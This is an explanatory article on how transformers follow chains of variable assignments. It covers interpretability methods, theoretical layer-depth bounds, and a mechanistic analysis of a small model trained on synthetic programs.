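# How transformers follow chains of variable assignments

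## The task: following a chain of variable assignments

In a computer program, a variable is a name that stands for a value. The assignment a=3 makes a stand for 3, and b=a makes b stand for whatever a stands for. A series of assignments that starts from a constant and sets each variable to the previous one is an assignment chain, and to dereference a variable is to follow its chain back to that constant. Transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models, face this task whenever they read code without running it. Researchers study the skill on very short artificial programs, in which no line taken alone settles the answer. Seven lines are enough for an example:

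```
1  d=7
2  f=d
3  a=3
4  b=a
5  e=b
6  c=b
7  c?
```

Line 7 is the query for c. Line 6 sets c to b, line 4 sets b to a, and line 3 sets a to 3, so the answer is 3, which is the root value of the chain. Each step from a variable to the right-hand side of its assignment is a hop. This chain has three hops, from c to b, b to a, and a to 3. Chain depth is the number of assignment lines from the queried variable to the constant, including the line that holds the constant, so c has a depth of 3 and a has a depth of 1. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) count the same way in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, for which they trained a small transformer on programs like this one. So do Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, a preprint on pretrained language models.

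The parent line of an assignment is the line that defines the variable on its right-hand side. Line 3 is the parent of line 4, and line 4 is the parent of line 6. Line 3 has no parent, because its right-hand side is a constant.

Lines 1, 2 and 5 are distractors, which means they don't affect the value of c. Lines 1 and 2 form a separate chain with the root value 7. Line 5 branches off the queried chain at b, so e also stands for 3. Distractors prevent shortcuts. If the program contained only one digit, a system could answer by copying it, but here copying the first digit would give 7. The choice of letters gives no clue to the answer either, since replacing every b with q still gives 3.

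A conventional computer runs such a program using addressable memory. Each variable name corresponds to a location where the machine can write a value and later read it back. An interpreter that runs the program from the top writes 3 to a's location. At line 4 it reads a's location and writes 3 to b's, and at line 6 it reads b's location and writes 3 to c's. By line 7, a single read is enough to answer the query. A lazy interpreter could instead store each right-hand side unevaluated and follow c to b to a to 3 only when the query arrives, which takes three reads in a row. Either way, the same instructions work for any variable names and values.

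A transformer has no instruction for writing to a named location. It processes all the lines of a program in parallel instead of running them in order, and unless it writes out intermediate steps, it has a fixed number of layers in which to reach the answer. So it isn't obvious how a transformer could dereference c, and the question bears on an older philosophical dispute over whether neural networks can bind variables to values.

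### The parts of a transformer that do the work

A transformer operates on tokens, the units into which it splits text. In the example, every letter, digit, equals sign and line break can count as one token. The model keeps a long vector at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token itself. The model's layers then run in sequence, each reading from the vectors at all positions and adding its results to them. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

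The vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so different groups of dimensions can hold different pieces of information at once. At the last token of line 4, for instance, the vector could hold the letter a, the fact that b is on the left of that line, and at some point the value 3. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is its answer.

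Each layer has a set of attention heads and a feedforward part that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, so the 3 on line 3 can reach the end of line 7 only through them.

What a head does at position *i* divides into matching and copying. For the matching, it computes a query vector from the residual stream $x_i$ and a key vector from the residual stream $x_j$ of each candidate position, and converts their dot products into weights that sum to 1 (leaving out a scaling factor):

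$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big)$$

For the copying, it takes a weighted sum of what the candidate positions hold and adds the result to position *i*:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Training sets the matrices $W$. Elhage and colleagues stress that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head reads, and that $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what it copies from there. A head can therefore match on a variable's name and copy a digit, which is roughly like reading from an address.

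In language models, a causal mask restricts the sums to positions *j* ≤ *i*, so attention at a line can draw only on that line and the ones above it. Each line can still attend to its parent line, because the programs define every variable before they use it. But the query is the last line, so nothing computed at lines 1 to 6 can depend on which variable it asks about. The model can single out the chain for c only at line 7.

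The heads in a layer all read the previous layer's output, so if the value 3 reaches line 4 in one layer, line 6 can read it from there only in a later layer.

### A single lookup

In the smallest piece of the problem, a appears next to 3 and later appears again, and the model has to retrieve the 3. A head in the first layer cannot do this alone. At the later a, it can compare earlier tokens only by what they are, and the digit 3 has no more to do with a than another digit in the sequence, such as 7. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains more generally that the token to retrieve and the repeated token initially share no information.

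A transformer can look up the value of a with two layers. If the 3 comes directly after a, a first-layer head at the 3 attends to the previous token and adds the name a to the residual stream at the 3 as a tag. In the second layer, a head at the later a queries for positions tagged a, finds the 3, and copies it. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in small attention-only models and named the second-layer head an induction head. Such heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers. In the example program, an equals sign separates a and 3, so the tagging head has to attend two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models in which a head attends somewhat further back than the previous token.

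Names and values in these programs are arbitrary, so a useful lookup must work for pairs that are new to the model. Induction heads meet this condition because they apply the same rule to any pair of tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of that following token.

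Variable–value pairs closely resemble the item–label pairs in *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025). In that paper, a two-layer model learned to gather each pair into a single position in its first layer, then match the item and copy the label in its second. The circuit is less tidy in larger models, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the core principle as unchanged.

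One such lookup resolves line 4, where the a on the right-hand side receives the value 3. Line 6 needs a second lookup. The b on its right-hand side matches the last token of line 4, which carries the tag b, and retrieves whatever that token holds by then. If the token already holds 3, line 6 receives 3 and the chain is resolved. If not, line 6 receives only the name a and needs another lookup. These two cases correspond to the eager and the lazy interpreter, and the transformer architecture does not require either one.

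### Interventions and probes

A given model may not work this way, even though a transformer could. Most of the evidence about what models actually do comes from two methods, and the example program can illustrate both.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces part of a model's internal state with the value it has on a changed input. Here the example is the base program, and the source program is a copy in which line 3 reads a=8. A model that can do the task answers 3 to the base and 8 to the source. We run the model on the source and save one state, such as the residual stream at the last token of line 4 as it enters layer 7. We then run the model on the base, substitute the saved vector at the same place, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer changes to 8, the vector carried the root value at that stage and later layers used it. If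 the answer remains 3, the value may not have reached that position yet, may already have moved to another, or may have taken a different route.

Repeating the swap for every token and every layer produces a map of where the value is as the computation proceeds. Swapping the state of the digit in line 3 before the first layer trivially changes the answer, because it is the same as editing the program. The effects of swaps at later layers are more interesting because they show where the value goes next.

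The changed input determines what the intervention can detect. Rewriting line 4 as b=d changes only a reference, not any digits, and makes the correct answer 7. A swap between these two programs therefore locates the link instead of the value. Jin and colleagues use both kinds of change but intervene in the opposite direction. They run the model on the altered program, restore one state from the original, and measure how much of the difference in logits comes back. Wu and colleagues record how often a swap makes the new number the model's top answer. The two measures can disagree because a swap may raise the logit of 8 considerably but still leave 3 ahead.

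An experimenter can also swap less than a whole vector, such as the output of a single head. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines the method and extends it to information spread over many dimensions. To do this, the experimenter transforms the vector to new coordinates, swaps some of them, and transforms it back. A high success rate supports the proposed account for the pairs of programs tested, but, as *PLOT* (2026) points out, it does not by itself prove that the network and the account match exactly.

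A linear probe tests what can be read from a model's internal vectors without changing the model. To build one for the example, a researcher runs the model on thousands of programs, saves one layer's vector at the end of some line in each, and labels it with the root value that the line's variable stands for. A classifier then learns to predict the label by computing a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each digit and picking the digit with the largest sum. If it also predicts correctly on new programs, the root value is linearly decodable at that position and layer. Jin and colleagues instead label each vector with the chain that its line belongs to.

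Alain and Bengio, who introduced such probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), observed that the successive layers of a network never add information about the input. In the example, too, the seven lines determine the answer before the first layer runs. A probe measures how far the network has put that answer into a usable form and, in a transformer, at which position.

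A linear probe's failure is hard to interpret because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. Even if a probe could read 3 from the vector at the end of line 5 with perfect accuracy, the model might never use that vector to answer a question about c. Only an intervention can determine whether it does.

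### Overwritten variables and recalled facts

Papers on assignment chains share much of their vocabulary with work on two other problems, and results do not transfer freely between them.

The example assigns each variable only once. Programs that overwrite variables pose a different problem, because the order of the lines then affects the answer. Inserting a=5 after line 3 changes c to 5, but inserting it after line 4 leaves c at 3, because b was assigned while a was still 3. A system that stored references and followed them only at the query would answer 5 in both cases. Task names are little help in telling the two problems apart. The "Variable Assignment" task in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) consists of updates such as a=a+b, which require carrying forward the current value of each variable, known as state tracking. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025)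 studies state tracking with a fixed set of objects that repeatedly change places, and finds that language models consistently learn one of two mechanisms for it.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows how much overwriting matters. It sorts programs into four tiers: variables set once to a constant, variables reset to new constants, variables updated from their own value (x=x+5), and variables that take or exchange one another's values. Open pretrained models did well on constants set once, did noticeably worse on resets, and failed on exchanges. Frontier models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families handled the two easier tiers, but their accuracy on the two harder ones fell as the programs grew longer, to near zero on the hardest problems.

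Neither the easiest nor the hardest tier of this scale corresponds to assignment chains. The easiest contains no references. The hardest contains assignments like x=y, but it is difficult because a fixed set of variables keeps changing value. In a chain of set-once variables, each link needs a new variable name, and earlier variables never change. A model's score on the hardest tier is weak evidence of how well it follows these chains, and vice versa.

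The other related task is following a chain of recalled facts. "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" also takes two hops, from a person to a country and from the country to its head of state. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes such questions as $e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i)$, where each relation $r_i$ leads from one entity to the next, and calls the intermediate entities bridge entities. Formally, this resembles following assignments from c to b to a. But the relation differs from hop to hop, while in an assignment chain it is always the equals sign. More importantly, the links are in the model's weights rather than in the prompt.

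A model can thus fail at recalled facts for reasons unrelated to following a chain. The preprint *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two-hop questions without written reasoning. The models answered 51 to 55% correctly when using facts they already knew. After fine-tuning on a new fact, such as a change of citizenship, they could state it 97 to 100% of the time, but answered only about 30% of the questions that needed it as an intermediate step. Shi then replaced the internal state at the bridge between the two hops with the model's own representation of the new country. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from between 21 and 28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. The model could therefore perform the second hop, and had failed largely because of how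 fine-tuning stored the first. Assignment chains rule out that explanation because every link is in the prompt.

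## Theory: how many layers a chain of a given depth needs

How long a chain a transformer can follow without writing out steps depends on how much it can get done in each layer. The chain below has a depth of 8:

```
1  a=3
2  b=a
3  c=b
4  d=c
5  e=d
6  f=e
7  g=f
8  h=g
9  h?
```

At least three algorithms can resolve the chain. All three start with the tagging layer described earlier, so from layer 2 on, any position can look up an earlier line by name and copy whatever that line's last token holds at that layer. Distractors would not change the layer counts, because a lookup by name skips them.

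### Three algorithms

In the simplest algorithm, the query position follows the chain backward. In layer 2, this position, the h on line 9, attends to line 8 and copies g from it. In layer 3, it attends to line 7, where g is assigned, and copies f. It holds a after layer 8 and 3 after layer 9. This is the lazy interpreter from the previous section, with one read per layer.

A transformer could also pass the value down the program, as an eager interpreter does. Line 1 holds 3 from the start. Line 2 copies the 3 in layer 2, line 3 copies it from line 2 in layer 3, and so on until line 8 has it after layer 8. The query then reads it in layer 9. The transformer can do this for separate chains at the same time, so a program with ten chains needs no more layers than its deepest chain alone.

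Pointer doubling is much faster. Each line looks up the line it refers to and copies that line's reference. In layer 2, line 8 looks up g on line 7 and copies f, while line 7 replaces its own f with e, and line 2 replaces a with 3. Every line now refers two hops back or already holds the constant. In layer 3, line 8 looks up f on line 6, which now refers to d, so line 8 copies d, four hops back. In layer 4, line 8 looks up d on line 4 and finds 3. The query reads the 3 in layer 5.

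| After layer | Walking back: the query holds | Passing values down: lines holding 3 | Pointer doubling: line 8 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | 1 | g |
| 2 | g | 1–2 | f |
| 3 | f | 1–3 | d |
| 4 | e | 1–4 | 3 |
| 5 | d | 1–5 | 3, and so does the query |
| 6 | c | 1–6 | |
| 7 | b | 1–7 | |
| 8 | a | 1–8 | |
| 9 | 3 | 1–8, and the query | |

For a chain of depth $D$, walking back and passing values down each take $D+1$ layers. Pointer doubling takes $\lfloor \log_2 D \rfloor + 2$, where the brackets mean rounding down. To reach this count at depths that are not powers of two, the query has to take part in the doubling from layer 2 instead of waiting for the last line. In the example, the query would then hold g, e, a and finally 3. The same five layers would be enough for any depth up to 15.

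| Chain depth | Walking back | Passing values down | Pointer doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| 64 | 65 | 65 | 8 |

The algorithms differ by one layer at depth 4 and by 57 layers at depth 64, so it is hard to tell them apart by counting layers in experiments on short chains.

### k-hop induction

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, analysed a task that is almost the same as following an assignment chain. They call it k-hop induction, because it repeats the step of an induction head k times. For a sequence $X$, one hop from position $i$ leads to the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of $X_i$:

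$$\mathrm{find}^1(i)=\max\{\,j\le i : X_{j-1}=X_i\,\},\qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i)=\mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

The answer at position $i$ is the token at $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$. In the paper's example, baebcabebdea, the last token is a. The previous a is followed by b, so the answer for one hop is b. The second hop starts from that b and searches only earlier tokens. The previous b is followed by c, so the answer for two hops is c.

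Deleting the equals signs and line breaks turns the program above into such a sequence, a3bacbdcedfegfhgh. From the final h, one hop leads to g, two to f, and eight to 3, so chain depth equals k.

The match with k-hop induction is not perfect. In k-hop induction the number of hops is fixed in advance, while a model that reads a program has to stop at the constant. Pointer doubling can handle this if lines that already hold a constant keep it. Branches can also send a hop to the wrong token. The program in the previous section contained both e=b and c=b. For the b in c=b, the most recent earlier b is the one in e=b, so the hop lands on the c that starts the next line instead of on what b was assigned. A head that matches only the tags on right-hand sides avoids this mistake without an extra layer.

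Sanford and colleagues proved that a causally masked transformer can solve k-hop induction with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, one attention head per layer and a width that does not grow with k or the sequence length. The first two layers of their construction work like an induction head, except that each position also stores the number of the position it finds. From layer 3 on, the heads match position numbers instead of names. Each position attends to the one it points to and copies the pointer stored there, so the pointers span two hops after layer 3, four after layer 4 and eight after layer 5. To handle values of k that are not powers of two, the layers also update a second pointer according to the binary digits of k.

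The shortcut depends on processing positions in parallel. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a state of limited size. Sanford and colleagues proved that, to follow k hops, such a network needs either at least k layers or a width of order $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the length of the sequence. With fewer than k layers, the width must therefore grow in proportion to $N$ for a fixed number of hops.

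### Can a transformer do it with fewer layers?

A narrow transformer probably can't use many fewer layers. The argument of Sanford and colleagues relies on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture about distributed computing, in which many machines exchange messages in rounds and none has enough memory for the whole input. The conjecture is that such machines need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two separate rings of $N/2$ nodes. It is a well-established assumption, but nobody has proved it.

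The proof uses the fact that machines of this kind can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. They can also rewrite a ring puzzle with k nodes as a k-hop sequence, in which every two hops move one node along the ring. After k hops, the position is back at the starting node if there are two rings, and at a different node if there is only one. A transformer that solved k-hop induction with far fewer than $\log k$ layers would thus let the machines solve the puzzle faster than the conjecture allows.

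The bound applies only when k grows as a power of the sequence length (at most its square root) and the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k. Some condition like this is needed because each position in this idealised model may compute any function of its own vector. If the vector were as wide as the program is long, one position could collect the entire program and compute the answer. The bound describes how depth must grow as k and the sequence length become large. Experiments on assignment programs use short programs and wide vectors, so the bound doesn't rule out a particular model resolving a particular chain in fewer layers.

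Other researchers have looked for limits that need no conjecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) contains a proof that a single layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is large compared with the layer's size, but the argument breaks down for more layers. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first unconditional proof for several layers. They showed that a decoder-only transformer with $L$ layers cannot compose $L$ functions in sequence when

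$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the dimension of each, $p$ the number of bits per entry and $n$ the prompt length. With $L+1$ layers, a very small model can do it.

The theorem's apparent limit of one hop per layer does not rule out pointer doubling in logarithmic depth for ordinary assignment chains, because in the task of Chen and colleagues the links are not settled until the end of the prompt. After the first step, each function takes two inputs, the result of the previous step and a choice that appears only at the end. In a program, this would correspond to lines that each offer several possible parents, followed by a list of which parent to use for each line. The causal mask prevents the model from using that list when it processes the earlier lines, so it can't usefully combine their references before the end. In an ordinary assignment chain, every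 link is settled as soon as its line appears, and the query only determines where to start. Chen and colleagues also found that an encoder, a transformer without the causal mask, needs only on the order of $\log L$ layers for the same task.

Their bound is also extremely weak at realistic sizes. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even for a model with $Hdp = 2$, the bound applies only to prompts of at least $2^{256}$ tokens. It is important because it holds without assumptions about complexity classes.

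### Fixed depth and unbounded chains

A transformer with 32 layers could resolve a chain of depth 31 by walking back, or one of depth more than two billion by pointer doubling. Both methods have a limit, and complexity theory gives a reason to think that no better method would remove it.

Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by threshold-gate circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends this result to transformers whose width grows polynomially with input length. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking repeated shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which most researchers believe is larger than TC⁰. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025)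 builds on Barrington's theorem.

We can turn any series of shuffles into an assignment program that sets each variable only once. Instead of overwriting the same five places, each shuffle gets five new variables, one for each place. Each new variable copies the variable from the previous step that holds the object moving into its place. Querying the last five variables gives the final arrangement. If a transformer of fixed depth could dereference chains of every length, it could therefore track shuffles of every length, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹. Unlike the bound from the ring puzzle, this argument also covers wide models, but it too depends on an unproved conjecture.

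Merrill and Sabharwal showed that letting depth grow slowly with input size is enough to overcome the limit for related problems. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can use more repetitions for longer inputs. Such a model can determine whether a path connects two nodes of a graph if the number of repetitions is proportional to the logarithm of the input size. It again uses doubling. A path of at most $2^{\ell+1}$ steps leads from i to j exactly when paths of at most $2^\ell$ steps lead from i to some node k and from k to j.

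Following an assignment chain is an easier case of this problem, because each line has at most one parent. In a general graph the model has to consider every possible intermediate node, and the construction uses $n^3$ blank tokens and some heads without a causal mask to do this. It needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ nodes, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes and 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion. Fixed-depth models do have a theoretical limit, but it is too high to explain why a model with dozens of layers would fail on a program of ten or twenty lines.

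### What training finds

These constructions show only that suitable weights exist. Most of the evidence on whether training produces them is experimental.

Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with two to six layers, on random sequences of 100 tokens over a four-letter alphabet. They trained each model on all hop counts k from 0 to 16 together, giving k at the start of the sequence. The two-layer model learned one hop but had an error rate of at least 10% on more. Three layers kept errors within 1% for up to two hops. Four layers did well up to four hops, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to 16, the largest number tested. Each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops the model could learn, as the theory suggests. Between powers of two, the models fell short of the formula, which would allow 15 hops with five layers rather than eight.

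The attention patterns also loosely resembled the doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. In the six-layer model, on one 16-hop input, a head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and heads in the next five layers attended to the positions one, one, two, three and eight hops back. Averages over ten inputs were similar. The researchers did not intervene on the heads, so the patterns don't show whether the model's answer depends on the information at those positions.

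The shallower models did better on large k than a purely compositional method would allow. Sanford and colleagues offer two reasons why the set-up made other solutions possible. The vectors had 128 dimensions, more than the number of tokens in the sequence, and with four letters the previous occurrence of any letter is usually close. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but added more parameters.

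Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar relation for shuffles of five objects, restricted to the even permutations. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest sequence $n$ on which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

$$\text{layers} = 4.8\,\log_2 n - 15.8,$$

so doubling the length took about five more layers. Their theoretical construction takes four. By this fit, 24 layers are enough for roughly 300 shuffles. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven.

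In both experiments, the depth that models needed to learn the task grew at about the rate the theory predicts. But the models trained on very many examples of a single task, up to 100 million sequences in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment. A solution that uses logarithmic depth may still be hard to learn under other conditions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) points to earlier experiments in which transformers had more trouble learning to find connections in larger graphs. On assignment programs, some models trained from scratch do resolve lines in parallel, but pretrained language models can follow only short chains despite their many layers.

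### Writing intermediate steps

A language model can get around the depth limit by writing out its steps. Every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through all the layers. For the chain above, it could write g, f, e, d, c, b, a and 3 in turn. Each of these takes a single lookup, which two layers can do, so longer chains don't need more layers as long as the model may write enough tokens and its lookups stay accurate.

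The number of written tokens has to grow with the chain. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k hops, unless its size is of order $N/k^6$. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that models with any fixed number of layers stay within TC⁰ if they write a number of steps proportional to $\log n$. Written steps are therefore less efficient than layers, since an extra layer can double the length of the chain, whereas an extra step in this scheme adds one hop.

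Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can find such a step-by-step method. They used a synthetic task named LEGO, in which each line also transforms the value it passes on:

$$x_0 = y_0,\qquad x_1 = g_1(x_0),\qquad x_2 = g_2(x_1),\ \dots$$

In a plain assignment chain, every $g$ leaves the value unchanged. The model writes the value of each variable in order. To write the next one, it must find the line with the current variable on its right-hand side and apply that line's $g$ to the current value. One layer is enough because the encoding packs each line into one position, which makes the tagging layer unnecessary.

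Training starts with chains of depth 2, which have only two lines, both relevant, so the attention can stay uniform while the feedforward part learns to apply $g$. It then moves to chains of depth 3, which include an irrelevant line, and the attention learns to match variable names. For one family of transformations, Huang and colleagues proved that training on these two depths generalizes to chains of length up to order $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is some constant between 0 and 1. In this family, exactly one transformation leads from any given value to any other, as with adding a number modulo 6.

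The proof depends on how sharply the model attends to the relevant lines, because longer programs contain more irrelevant lines and each takes a little attention. After training, the share of attention on irrelevant lines is at most of order $1/d^{c}$, so the proof works for programs with up to about $d^{c}$ of them.

The result is weaker if the transformations include all permutations of the values. Many permutations then send the current value to the correct next one, so the model often gets the right answer from the wrong line. Training therefore does less to concentrate its attention, and the model is guaranteed to handle only twice as many steps as it was trained on. Huang and colleagues proved that it can go further by training on its own output. The model writes solutions for chains twice as long as before, trains on them, and can then solve chains twice as long again, until the chain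 uses up all the available variable names. In their experiments, training on short chains generalized to much longer chains for addition modulo 6 than for permutations of five values, and repeated self-training largely removed the difference.

The theorems require several simplifications. Huang and colleagues fix most of the attention weights at zero, train the attention and the feedforward part separately, cap the model's output scores and let the vocabulary grow without limit. Each of their programs contains one chain, with no distractors. The initial training also supplies the correct intermediate values, so the model doesn't have to learn that writing them down helps.

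## A model trained on assignment programs: the mechanism it ends with

Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on assignment chains of depth 4. Twelve layers are more than enough to solve these chains by walking back from the query, passing values down the program or doubling pointers, so the model's accuracy couldn't show which method it had learned. They used interchange interventions to trace the root value through the model after training.

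### The programs and the model

Every program in the study consists of 16 assignments and a query. Variables are lowercase letters, constants are single digits, and each character is a token, including the equals signs and line breaks. The program below comes from Variable Scope, the interactive website that accompanies the paper, but here it has a different query:

```
 1  a=8
 2  b=a
 3  c=6
 4  d=c
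 5  e=d
 6  f=2
 7  g=b
 8  h=f
 9  i=h
10  j=7
11  k=g
12  l=j
13  m=i
14  n=l
15  o=k
16  p=e
17  #n:
```

Line 14 sets n to l, line 12 sets l to j, and line 10 sets j to 7, so n has a depth of 3. The other constants, 8, 6 and 2, begin distractor chains. The website queries o instead and labels the program "4-hop", although o has a depth of 5 by the paper's definition.

A random generator writes the programs line by line. Each line has a 30% chance of assigning a constant and otherwise refers to an earlier variable. The generator weights each chain by the cube of its length, so a chain of four lines is 64 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. It chooses the query variable with the same weighting, then rejects some programs to make depths 1 to 4 equally common.

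Wu and colleagues chose this procedure after early experiments with simpler programs, in which models could rely on shortcuts such as answering with the root value of the longest chain. The cubic weighting produces several long chains per program, so that shortcut often fails. But it also means that the root values of long chains tend to be near the top of the program, because a chain that starts early has more lines in which to grow.

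Of the 500,000 programs, 450,000 were for training, 1,000 for validation and 49,000 for testing. The model resembles GPT-2 and has 37.8 million parameters, with 8 attention heads in each layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Unlike GPT-2, it uses rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens rather than on their absolute positions. Training started from random weights and used only the training programs, with 15 passes through them. The model was more than 99.9% accurate on the test programs and did well at every depth.

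### The path of the root value

For each test program, Wu and colleagues made a copy with a different root value, such as j=4 instead of j=7, and replaced single vectors in the model's run on the original with vectors from its run on the copy.

The relevant lines are in different places in every program, so the researchers chose positions by their role. They swapped vectors at the right-hand-side token of each line in the queried chain, at the query variable, and at the colon after it, where the model gives its answer. In most programs whose answer is not on line 1, the positions where swaps work form a path down the chain:

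| Layers | Where the root value is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The constant | 7 on line 10 |
| 7–8 | The line that refers to the constant's variable | j on line 12 |
| 8–9 | Lines further along the chain | l on line 14 |
| 10 | The query variable | n on line 17 |
| 11 | On its way to the output | The colon on line 17 |

This is close to the eager interpreter's method. The value moves from line to line, roughly one hop per layer, and reaches the query near the end. The glossary on Variable Scope distinguishes copying a value to each variable from storing a pointer to it, and describes copying as impractical for systems that manipulate symbols. Yet the path in the table looks like copying, because by layer 9 the model has put the 7 on lines 12 and 14 as well as on line 10. Each copy still depends on a lookup. For line 12, for example, the model has to find the line that defines j.

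Wu and colleagues then swapped the outputs of individual heads to see which ones move the value, using only programs with the answer after line 2. The first hop from the constant depends mainly on head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6) and to a lesser extent on 7.7. The second and third hops depend mainly on heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move the value to the colon.

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third hop. A head applies the same matrices at every position, so 8.3 can work on both hops only if the lines involved encode their names and values in a similar form. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses similar representations across hops and positions. A model that had memorized a separate procedure for each hop would not need similar representations.

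The model needs lookup heads in successive layers, and training has to set the weights of each one separately, whereas an interpreter can reuse a single lookup instruction.

The path is harder to follow in programs of depth 4. Swaps work at the constant and at the next line of the chain, but the signal then disappears in the final model, even though the model answers these programs almost perfectly. In a related analysis of checkpoints from across training, the signal at the later lines is weak rather than absent. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the difficulty of tracking longer chains. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect accuracy, since difficulty should also cause wrong answers. The value may instead reach the output by a route that swaps at single positions along the chain do not reveal. For example, if two positions each carry a copy of the value,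 replacing one may leave the answer unchanged.

The list of heads describes a single trained network. Wu and colleagues trained five more from different random starting points and found that they learned in similar stages, but the interventions were only on the original network. Different heads could well do the same work in another network.

### A direct route from line 1

Changing the query in the example to k gives a chain of depth 4, from k through g, b and a to the 8 on line 1. The model mostly bypasses this chain. Layer 1 moves the 8 straight to the colon at the end of the program. Swapping the colon's vector as it enters layer 2 changes the answer in more than 80% of programs whose answer is on line 1. This direct route is the main one for such programs at depths 2, 3 and 4, while those of depth 1 seem to use both routes.

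A lookup by name takes at least two layers, so after one layer the model can't have followed a chain, and nothing at the colon can indicate yet that line 1 holds the answer. Most likely, the model copies the constant from line 1 to the colon in every program, and later layers override it if the query leads elsewhere. This is the simplest form of the early-line heuristic, which the model has kept from an earlier stage of training. Variable Scope also lets users follow the scores of the possible answers through the layers, and its guide describes a competition between the constant on line 1 and the correct answer.

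Rotary position embeddings may explain how the first layer finds the right constant. A head in that layer can use only each token's identity and its distance. In a program with 16 assignments of four tokens each, the final colon always comes 64 tokens after the constant on line 1. A head that attends to digits at about that distance would find the constant without using any variable names. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, the route should fail in programs of other lengths.

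### Names and numbers in separate subspaces

The lookups on the longer route work only if the 7 on line 10 carries the name j as well as its own value. Wu and colleagues looked for the name and the value in different parts of the residual stream. They collected vectors at the right-hand-side tokens of queried chains, leaving out programs with the answer on line 1. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 512 dimensions to the 256 directions along which the vectors vary most.

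They then trained two linear classifiers on these 256 components, one to predict the number on the right-hand side of the line and the other to predict the variable name on its left. Both had a penalty that pushes weights to zero unless they help with the prediction. Ten components remained for numbers and 26 for names. These happen to be the numbers of digits and letters in the programs, although a stronger or weaker penalty could have left fewer or more.

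To test whether the model uses the selected components, Wu and colleagues swapped them between programs and left the rest of each vector unchanged. Swapping the 10 number components succeeded 92.17% of the time, and swapping the 26 name components succeeded 87.08% of the time. According to Variable Scope, the number swaps change the value the model outputs, and the name swaps change which variable it looks up.

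In the example, a number swap makes the model treat the 7 on line 10 as a different digit, and a name swap makes it treat the 7 as the value of a different variable. The name works like an address and the number like the content stored there, which is why Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. The result fits the two-layer lookup described earlier, in which names serve as tags.

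Swapping ten components, about 2% of the residual stream's dimensions, is usually enough to change the answer. But Wu and colleagues do not report a comparison with other sets of 10 or 26 components, or whether swapping the number leaves the name intact and vice versa. The success rates are therefore stronger evidence that each set matters than that the two are independent.

### No complete table of variables

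Wu and colleagues tested whether the model keeps a table of every variable's current value by training a separate linear probe for each layer on the vectors at the line breaks. Each probe predicted the value of all 26 letters after each line, with the ten digits and "unassigned" as the possible answers.

The probes mostly failed. The best one, at layer 6, found the correct value for 30.87% of the assigned variables and got the complete table right in 8.90% of cases. The probes at the other layers got between 7.71% and 8.88% of the tables right.

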